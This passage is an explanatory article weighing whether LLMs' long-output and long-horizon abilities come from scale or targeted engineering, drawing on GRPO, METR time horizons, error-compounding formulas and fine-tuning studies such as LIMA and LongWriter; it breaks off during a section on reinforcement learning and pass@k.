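# Do Long Output and Long-Horizon Ability Come from Scale or from Targeted Engineering?

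## What long output, long horizon and scale mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and research agents run on these models. For some years, a model asked for a 10,000-word article wrote about 2,000 words, and it usually failed partway through a task with a few dozen dependent steps. By 2026, the best models could work on a single task for hours. Some researchers credit the change mostly to scale, meaning larger models, more training data and more computing power. Others credit targeted engineering, meaning deliberate work on the training data, the training objective, the model's design and the software around it. The words "long", "scale" and "emerges" each have more than one meaning in this debate, so this section defines them first.

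### How a model writes, and how it stops

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the extended text.

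This loop stops when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token from the vocabulary, so the loop doesn't fix the length of an answer in advance. The model learns where that token belongs from its training texts, the same way it learns spelling.

An answer can also be cut off by a limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, gives separate codes for responses that ended naturally, hit the developer's output limit or filled the context window. This code is the first thing to check when a model writes only 2,000 words, because a natural ending and a cutoff need different remedies.

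The context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once, including what it has already written. It is much larger than the permitted output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens and the same output limit for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. An output of 128,000 tokens would be roughly 96,000 words, the length of a novel, but a model can read a very long input and still produce its end token after two pages.

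### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over a vast body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. All later training is called post-training, and it has three main forms.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue next-token training, but on example answers they want the model to imitate. The model learns the length of those answers as well as their content.

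In preference optimisation, people or another model judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers often first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements. This process can favour answers of a particular length without developers noticing. To limit this bias when building the reward model for its R1 system, the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the chosen and rejected answers at comparable lengths across 66,000 pairs (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

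Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a problem, and a reward model or a fixed check (such as a known answer or a set of software tests) scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Developers combine these forms. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 in four stages: SFT on a few thousand examples, RL with rule-based rewards, SFT on about 800,000 samples (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024), and a second round of RL that added preference rewards for its last 400 steps.

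One RL method matters for much of the evidence on length. DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before it trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G attempts at the same prompt and compares each attempt with the others. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it, is

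$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ is the mean reward of the G attempts and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, that attempt gets +3.87. If none is right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

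The last case is a problem for long tasks. A group with equal scores adds nothing to the reward-driven update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it (a rollout is an attempt). A model that never finishes a 200-step task therefore gets no signal from its failures, unless the developers give partial credit or supply easier versions. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University handled both cases by discarding prompts on which all attempts were right or all were wrong, and sampling more prompts until the batch was full. Adding this change, the last in a series, raised their model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

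Basic GRPO is also coarse because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A 30,000-token solution with one error near the end therefore fares no better than one that was wrong from the first line.

### Agents, turns and steps

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs the loop, passes on the tool calls and returns their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always tests the scaffold and the model together, which makes it hard to credit a good result to either alone. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its reasoning, actions and results.

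A turn is one exchange with the model. A step is a single unit of work, and one turn may contain many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with an artificial task. The model gets a table that pairs common words with whole numbers. Each turn names one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Looking up and adding one number is a step, and the experimenters choose how many steps each turn contains. In ordinary work, such as repairing a program, nobody can say exactly how many steps there are.

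With these terms it is possible to separate three abilities that people run together when they talk about length.

- **Long output** is a single answer of thousands of words or more, written in one generation. A 10,000-word history of a city is an example. The difficulty is to keep going without padding, repetition or contradiction.
- **Long reasoning** is a long stretch of thinking tokens, the text that a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek's models may write thousands of tokens about an AIME problem whose answer is one whole number.
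- A **long-horizon task** needs many dependent steps, so that an early error can spoil later ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a research group that measures what AI agents can do, gives as its typical case the repair of a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

A task can require long output without much long-horizon ability, or the reverse. A city history is long, but a weak third chapter need not ruin the ninth. An agent repairing code may take a hundred actions to make a three-line change. The two abilities overlap when a model carries out many dependent steps in one stretch of reasoning. Long context, the ability to use a long input, is different from both. As Sinha and colleagues note, it helps a model carry out long tasks but concerns the length of the input.

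### Two ways to measure a horizon

Sinha and colleagues define task accuracy as the share of attempts that reach a given step without any mistake, and horizon length as the first step at which that share falls below a chosen threshold, usually 50%. They separately define step accuracy as the chance that a single step is correct, whether or not the running total was already wrong.

Time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate against the human times. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

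GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has been measured on both kinds of scale. In the adding task it completed 2,176 steps in one turn, at a stricter threshold of 80%. METR put its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Neither figure can be converted into the other. At five seconds per addition, a person would need about three hours for 2,176 additions, but under METR's rules this would not be a three-hour task, because several people could each add up part of the list. METR gives the example of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, which it regards as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

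Conversely, agents often write code in one go that a person would develop by trial and error, so a task that takes a person several hours may take an agent fairly few actions, and most of the difficulty may lie in one of them. A model that became more reliable at easy steps could therefore multiply its horizon length with little change in its time horizon, so evidence about one measure is weak evidence about the other.

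### What counts as scale

Developers have scaled up language models mainly by increasing computation, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). No single number measures all three. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher but took a similar amount of computation to train. Scale in the strict sense means more of any of the three, with no change in method.

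Targeted engineering changes the method in order to lengthen output or horizon. Developers might add very long sample answers to the SFT data, alter the architecture so that the model handles distant text better, or write a scaffold that keeps notes in a file. The change can be as small as one setting. While training R1-Zero, the version of R1 that had no SFT, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and the score jumped at that point. Raising the limit also added some compute, because each attempt could run longer.

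Other cases are harder to classify, such as an increase in RL compute. It looks like scale if developers only train for longer on the same problems with the same rewards, and like engineering if they use the compute on new tasks chosen for their length. Most real increases probably combine the two, and companies seldom publish enough to separate them.

Adding more data of a chosen kind can also count as either scale or engineering. *DeepSeekMath* reports tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters that solved 2.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. Training it on another 400 billion tokens of general text left the score at 2.9%, and a further 150 billion tokens of mathematical text then raised it to 19.1%. In a separate test, training on 150 billion tokens from a collection made up mostly of scientific papers gave a score of 2.7%. All of this is scale by token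 count, but the gain depended on which tokens DeepSeek chose. Selecting data to improve a particular ability counts as engineering, even if the quantity is enormous.

### What "emerges" can mean

Both sides say that long output or long-horizon ability "emerges". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that people use the word both for sudden jumps with scale and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. When discussing length, it helps to separate three claims.

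One claim is that an ability appears with size alone. For example, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. Applied to length, the claim would be that a bigger model built and trained the same way gives longer answers or works over longer horizons.

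There is an older dispute behind this meaning. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets L tokens in a row right with a probability of about p to the power L. For a 50-token answer, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the chance of a perfect answer from 0.5% to 61%, so steady improvement can look sudden. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, and GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues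 counted wrong tokens instead. Wei and colleagues had already granted that such scoring can hide gradual gains, but thought it an incomplete explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported abrupt improvements even under continuous scores, once a model's pretraining error fell below a certain level. On long tasks, users often need the whole answer to be right, so a jump in the all-or-nothing score can be real in practice even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

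A different claim is that responses grow longer under a general reward that doesn't depend on length. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and for placing its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, yet the average response grew steadily during training. This favours the view that longer reasoning develops without being targeted. But RL is a deliberate stage of training, and DeepSeek also chose the problems and the length cap, so the example partly supports the engineering view too.

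The remaining claim is that the ability is latent, meaning that the base model already has it and light training or the right prompt brings it out. *DAPO* describes rule-based rewards in this way, as "activating the base model's reasoning capability". If so, pretraining at scale produced the ability and a small amount of engineering made it usable, and the two sides are arguing over how much credit scale and engineering each deserve. The usual test is to change a model very little and measure how much it improves. The growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses can't show whether the ability was latent, because responses would grow longer whether RL created the habit of long reasoning or strengthened a weak form of it in the base model.

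## The case that scale is enough

### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dates his version of the scale view to 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He claims that clever techniques and new methods matter little, and that seven things decide how capable a model becomes. Three are raw compute, the amount of data and the length of training. Another is the quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad. The fifth is an objective that keeps working as the model grows, such as next-token prediction or RL towards a goal. The last two, normalisation and conditioning, keep the numbers inside the network stable so that a very large training run doesn't break down.

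Only the three quantities on Amodei's list are scale in the strict sense. Choosing data and choosing an objective are changes of method, so the view is less opposed to engineering than its name suggests. In DeepSeek's test with mathematical text, the choice of tokens mattered more than their number, which is consistent with the list. Amodei denies that each new ability needs its own technique. On this view, developers should not need to invent a special objective for long answers or a special design for long tasks.

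Amodei argues from the history of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a small body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. The ability to generalise appeared only with GPT-2, which learned from a wide collection of web pages. He thinks RL is taking the same course, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," he told Patel. He meant that scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. He gave no figures, though Patel had just said that RL had no publicly known scaling law.

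Patel also asked why companies build training environments to teach models particular programs, such as Slack, if general learning ability comes with scale. Amodei replied that developers use these environments, like varied text in pretraining, to give models breadth, and don't expect to cover every skill. He was least sure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, and one of his three examples was writing a novel, which is a long-output task. So even a leading holder of the view is more confident about long-horizon work in software than about long prose.

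Amodei said of long contexts, "This isn't a research problem. This is an engineering and inference problem." Patel had said that users notice models getting worse as the context fills up. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with longer ones. The remedy is to train at the longer length and find enough memory to serve it. He therefore grants that length requires deliberate work, but disagrees with the engineering side about whether that work needs new ideas.

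### How small gains compound

Larger models usually improve on short tests by a few points at a time. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (2024), Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, told Patel why such gains might matter far more on long tasks. He said agents had not taken off because they lacked "nines of reliability", meaning the nines in a success rate such as 99.9%. A model that fails one task in ten cannot chain ten tasks together. He thought the next increase in model size might add the missing nine even if the pretraining error barely changed, so useful agents might arrive rather suddenly.

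The arithmetic is the same as for all-or-nothing scores. If a single error ruins the task, a model with step accuracy p completes t steps with a probability of p to the power t. At the horizon length H this probability equals the chosen success rate s, so p to the power H equals s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the step accuracy. At a step accuracy of 99%, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 693 steps.

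| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress. A model whose horizon starts at one step and doubles repeatedly needs step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and so on. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before, so scores on a short test level off while the horizon keeps growing at the same rate.

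The gains look small partly because accuracy cannot go above 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors out of ten, which is a large improvement. When errors are rare, the horizon at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold longer horizon always requires a tenfold lower error rate. The formula does not give the amount of compute needed for that reduction, which can only be determined by experiment.

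Sinha and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration because it assumes that step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. These assumptions may not hold for real models. Self-correction would strengthen the case for scale, since a model that makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them would get as far as one with 99.9% accuracy. If errors led to more errors, the horizon would be shorter, and Sinha and colleagues did find that accuracy fell as the adding task went on. The formula also suits the adding task better than a city history, which can contain a dozen small mistakes and still be useful.

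Douglas later gave up this explanation. In May 2025, after moving to Anthropic, he told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that missing nines of reliability were probably not what had held agents back. He now blamed a lack of context, changes that spread over many files, and loosely defined work that takes a lot of discovery. He said models did well when they had a good feedback loop. His colleague Trenton Bricken kept to the older explanation in the same conversation. If Douglas is right, p depends on how well people have defined the task and how the model learns whether a step worked, so it isn't a single number that rises with size.

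### The opposite conclusion from the same formula

Yann LeCun (2023), then the chief AI scientist at Meta, showed the same equation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 2023 as an argument against language models. He wrote e for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

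which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If one token in a thousand goes wrong, a 2,000-word answer of about 2,700 tokens has a 7% chance of being correct. For a 10,000-word answer the chance is about two in a million. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models, which write one token after another, "are doomed", and that nothing short of a major redesign would fix them. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, repeated the slide at Harvard and described the redesign he had in mind. His proposed system would predict the results of possible actions with an internal model of the world, then search for the sequence that best meets its goals. According to the trade news site PPC Land, he was still presenting the formula in September 2025, with a note that it assumes independent errors.

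The algebra is consistent with both LeCun's conclusion and Douglas's. A long enough answer will almost certainly fail if e is fixed, but an answer of any given length will probably succeed if e is small enough. LeCun treats e as imposed by the model's design, whereas proponents of scale expect it to keep falling as models grow.

They also disagree about whether a model can recover from its errors. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Brando Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions the assumption that errors are independent and unrecoverable. Miranda, who also co-wrote the *Mirage* paper on emergence, proposes testing this assumption with data from systems in which a checking program guides the model. If a formula that allows for recovery fits the data better than LeCun's formula, LeCun's argument fails as a description of those systems.

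GPT-5's result on the adding task counts against the strong form of LeCun's claim. To complete 2,176 steps with 80% success, a model that never corrected itself would need an error rate of about one step in 10,000, and an even lower rate per token, because each step takes several tokens. GPT-5 did this without the redesign that LeCun called for. But it also used long reasoning, which developers train with RL, so the result doesn't show that size alone lowered the error rate.

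### A half-life for agents

Ordinary tasks have no agreed number of steps, which makes the formula hard to apply outside artificial tests. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a philosopher at Oxford, got round this by using human working time instead. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length T is then

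$$S(T) = 0.5^{\,T/T_{50}}$$

where T₅₀ is METR's time horizon at 50% success. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's model predicts that the time horizon at 80% success should be ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the horizon at 50%. METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the measurements. For 99% success, his model predicts a horizon only about one seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, or less than a minute of human work for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

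Ord also drew his curves over METR's results for six agents. His curves fitted about as well as METR's own and needed one adjustable number per agent instead of two, though he ran no formal test. Human success rates fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would leave them with a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord pointed out that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

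In February 2026 he withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(T) = e^{-(T/\lambda)^k}$$

λ sets the overall time scale, and k sets how the risk changes during a task. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower k means the risk falls as the work proceeds. Hamilton found k values around 0.6 for the AI agents and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model implies, and worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, so the 25% measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies between the two models' predictions. The falling risk may come from differences between tasks rather than from agents becoming steadier as they work. Ord noted in 2025 that if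 some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average across them will show a falling risk even when the risk within each task is constant.

As time horizons grew over several years, k hardly changed, and nearly all the improvement came through λ, which lowers the risk at every point in a task. Progress on long tasks has therefore looked like a general fall in the failure rate, with no sign of a separate skill for the later stages. This is the more useful finding for the scale view, because one would expect it if general capability were driving the progress. But the curves don't show what lowered the failure rate, and better training data or a better scaffold could lower it just as evenly as a larger model.

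### What a longer horizon costs to train

Even if reliability rises with scale, training on long tasks might cost too much to be practical. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how the cost grows. They worked at OpenAI and used small networks trained from scratch, mostly on video games. Game scores don't rise smoothly with compute, so they graded each network by the least compute with which any network of its type could reach the same score. On this measure, performance I followed a power law:

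$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{c_1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{c_2}{E^{\gamma}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game and the rest are fitted constants. It follows that the best model size for a compute budget C has the form N = aCᵇ. The exponent b gives the rate at which the best size grows with the budget. The coefficient a shifts the whole relationship up or down.

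The experimenters built a toy task to vary the horizon. A network names a handwritten digit and immediately receives a reward of 1 or 0. They made the training method share the credit for each reward with earlier answers as well, over a span h that they varied from 1 to 256. A longer span credits more answers that had nothing to do with the reward, which adds noise, so the network needs more examples to learn.

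The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the horizon length, h, as Hilton and colleagues' theory had predicted, though the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient in the scaling law. The exponent appeared to shift only a little, which they attributed to larger networks not having trained for long enough. Once h is large, a tenfold longer horizon should therefore require about ten times as much training for a model of a given size, a large increase but one that more compute can meet.

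The toy task, however, leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. Each digit was drawn at random regardless of the network's earlier answers, so an early error could not spoil a later step. Hilton and colleagues also excluded tasks on which useful feedback is hard to obtain. When only finished work is rewarded, the compounding formula implies that the amount of training needed rises much more steeply with task length. A model with 95% step accuracy completes a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts, so RL would almost never have a success to learn from. At 99%, it succeeds about once in seven attempts. RL can therefore work on longer tasks when it starts from a better model, which is a good argument for scaling pretraining first.

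Douglas told Patel in 2025 that language models avoid the long unproductive stage that older RL systems went through because pretraining has already taught them to solve some of the basic tasks. From there, he said, developers can choose between using more compute and paying people to build intermediate rewards and easier exercises. He expected that compute alone would eventually produce long-horizon ability if the final reward was good enough. In his account, targeted work saves money but isn't strictly necessary.

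Letting an agent take more steps helps only up to a point. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents built on language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, varying the limit on actions per attempt. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, success rose with the limit and then levelled off, while the cost kept rising. They suggest that the plateau depends on both the task's difficulty and the agent's ability. If so, a more capable model should benefit from a higher limit.

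### What the view predicts

The central prediction is that a larger model should complete longer tasks than a smaller one with the same post-training. This should hold on tasks made of many simple steps, even when smaller models already get nearly every step right, and halving the error rate should roughly double the number of steps a model completes. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models completed more turns of the adding task. The view would be doubtful if a small model with special training on long tasks regularly beat a much larger one without it.

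For long output, the equivalent prediction is that a larger model fine-tuned on the same short answers would write longer ones. The arguments from compounding give little reason to expect this, because they concern the chance of an error at each step, while an answer's length depends on where the model has learned to put its end-of-sequence token. A larger model might well learn to stop after 2,000 words more reliably than a small one.

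## The case that these abilities need deliberate work

Supporters of targeted engineering doubt that size alone will enable a model to write longer answers or complete long tasks. Some take the strong view that developers must build these abilities because ordinary training doesn't contain the material for them. Others take the weaker view that pretraining supplies a latent ability, which a small amount of well-chosen training brings out. The two groups disagree about how much targeted training a model needs and what a larger base model contributes.

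### What ordinary training leaves out

The strong form of this case starts with the fact that a model learns output length from its SFT examples, few of which are long. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of chat fine-tuning answers longer than 2,000 words at about 0.1%. It builds on LongWriter, an earlier project that traced the limit on output length to the longest answers in the fine-tuning data.

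Where a model stops writing can depend entirely on SFT. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used an end-of-turn token that was absent from pretraining, so the model could learn when to stop only from its 1,000 fine-tuning examples, trimmed to 2,048 tokens. But models don't exactly copy the lengths of their training examples. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) trained one model on the LIMA examples and another on examples less than half as long, and the two gave answers of similar length to ordinary questions.

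Long tasks raise a different problem because web pages mostly record finished work. A published program rarely comes with the commands that failed, the error messages and the checks that finally passed. The Agents-A1 team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), give this as a reason for constructing such records themselves. Some web pages do contain them, though. A forum thread about a broken program, for example, may record several attempts and their results.

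The last argument for the strong form concerns the training objective. For a text of T tokens, next-token training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token after all the earlier ones. No term measures whether chapter nine agrees with chapter three. Zhou and colleagues saw how far this loss can diverge from quality. As fine-tuning went on, their model got worse at predicting 2,000 held-out forum answers, while ChatGPT graded its own answers as better. They ended up choosing the final version by hand.

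This argument applies only to models that predict imperfectly. The terms of the sum add up to the log-probability of the whole text, so a perfect predictor would write texts as consistent as its sources. Real models are imperfect, and training does little to correct a contradiction between distant chapters because it may affect only a few tokens among thousands.

### When every attempt fails

RL can reward a whole text or a finished task, which seems to fill the gap. But under GRPO, a group of attempts with equal scores teaches nothing. If q = pᵗ is the chance of completing t steps, as in the compounding formula, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

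$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - q^G - (1-q)^G$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used groups of eight attempts. With groups of that size and 90% accuracy per step, a model completes a 10-step task 35% of the time, and about 97% of groups contain the mix of successes and failures it needs to learn. At 50 steps, the success rate falls to 0.5%, and only about 4% of groups contain that mix. At 100 steps, only about one group in 4,700 does.

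Discarding the useless groups, as the *DAPO* team did, keeps each update informative but doesn't reduce the compute each attempt takes. In the 50-step case, developers would have to sample about 25 groups for every one they kept. Yue and colleagues found that this filter already needed three to six times as many samples on mathematics problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning are the ones that provide no signal.

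Developers can restore the training signal deliberately, for example with a curriculum of gradually longer tasks, which *h1* (2025) builds by chaining easy problems together. Better pretraining can also restore it, as the scale view holds. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, 98% of groups contain both successes and failures even on 50-step tasks.

### Small amounts of training

The classic statement of the weak form is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RL. Crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In a separate test, training a 7-billion-parameter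 model on up to 16 times as much data of one kind did not improve it.

The experiment's closest test of long tasks was multi-turn conversation. The 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained it again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the natural explanation is that the model already had the ability. However, the researchers graded the replies themselves, and the ten conversations were far shorter than a task with hundreds of dependent steps.

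Zhao and colleagues also used 1,000 examples, as *LIMA* did, but chose them by length alone. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000. When GPT-4 compared its answers with those of a model trained on the *LIMA* examples, it preferred the Alpaca-trained model's in 46% of cases and the *LIMA*-trained model's in 28%. The study provides little evidence about long output because it measured the quality of ordinary answers.

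Chen and colleagues studied long output, starting with LongWriter's 6,000 examples. They found that about 71% of the prompts didn't ask for any particular length. They removed those, then dropped every example whose answer missed the requested length by a wide margin, which left 666. Their length score runs from 0 to 100. An answer half as long as requested gets 50, and one a third as long gets 0.

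Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 48.9 before this training. It reached only 52.8 after training on all 6,000 examples mixed with as many ordinary chat examples, but 70.4 after training on the 666 alone. Mixing in 20 ordinary examples for each long one raised the score to 75.6, while the score for writing quality fell slightly from its starting point, from 85.9 to 83.4. On another model, GLM4-9B, the recipe nearly matched LongWriter's result (77.4 against 78.6) with less than 4% as many training instances, partly because Chen and colleagues began with a finished chat model, whereas LongWriter began with a base model that still had to learn to chat.

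Their results also give a reason not to credit everything to special training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the next model in the series and no larger, scored 66.4 before any of this work. Alibaba had enlarged the pretraining data and revised the post-training, so the rise from 48.9 could come from data scale, engineering or both.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured how far fine-tuning can stand in for scale. They took partly trained copies of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K and three other benchmarks. With only a few examples in the prompt, a model scored near chance until its pretraining loss fell below a threshold. Fine-tuning on the task moved the threshold towards weaker models, and more data moved it further. They fitted the curve

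$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples and the rest are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt let them predict when larger models would show the ability without fine-tuning. The predictions reached up to about four times the compute ahead on two benchmarks and about twice on the others.

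Over that range, then, task-specific training and pretraining are partly interchangeable. Snell and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or helps the ability form sooner. They also suspected that it might work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Later tests of the latent-ability view

These studies used models that are now several generations old, and critics soon questioned the hypothesis behind them. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on 1,000 general examples in the *LIMA* style with training on 1,000 examples of the tested task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The task-specific examples produced much better results. If post-training taught only format, the difference should have been small.

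Part of the disagreement came from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task, given access to a model's parameters. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or adjustments to the parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so the reported lengths are upper limits, taken from a search for short programs that worked.

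On GSM8K, a program of only 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, brought the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. No base model in the study scored above 29.6% unaided. For SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters, the score kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, though the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

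Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and post-training makes it easy to reach. They tested this on short tasks in school arithmetic, translation and instruction following. A few hundred bytes might not be enough to unlock an hour of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The strong and weak forms differ on RL, which developers rely on for long reasoning and for agents. If RL only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do, pretraining sets the limit. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%, so testing with a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

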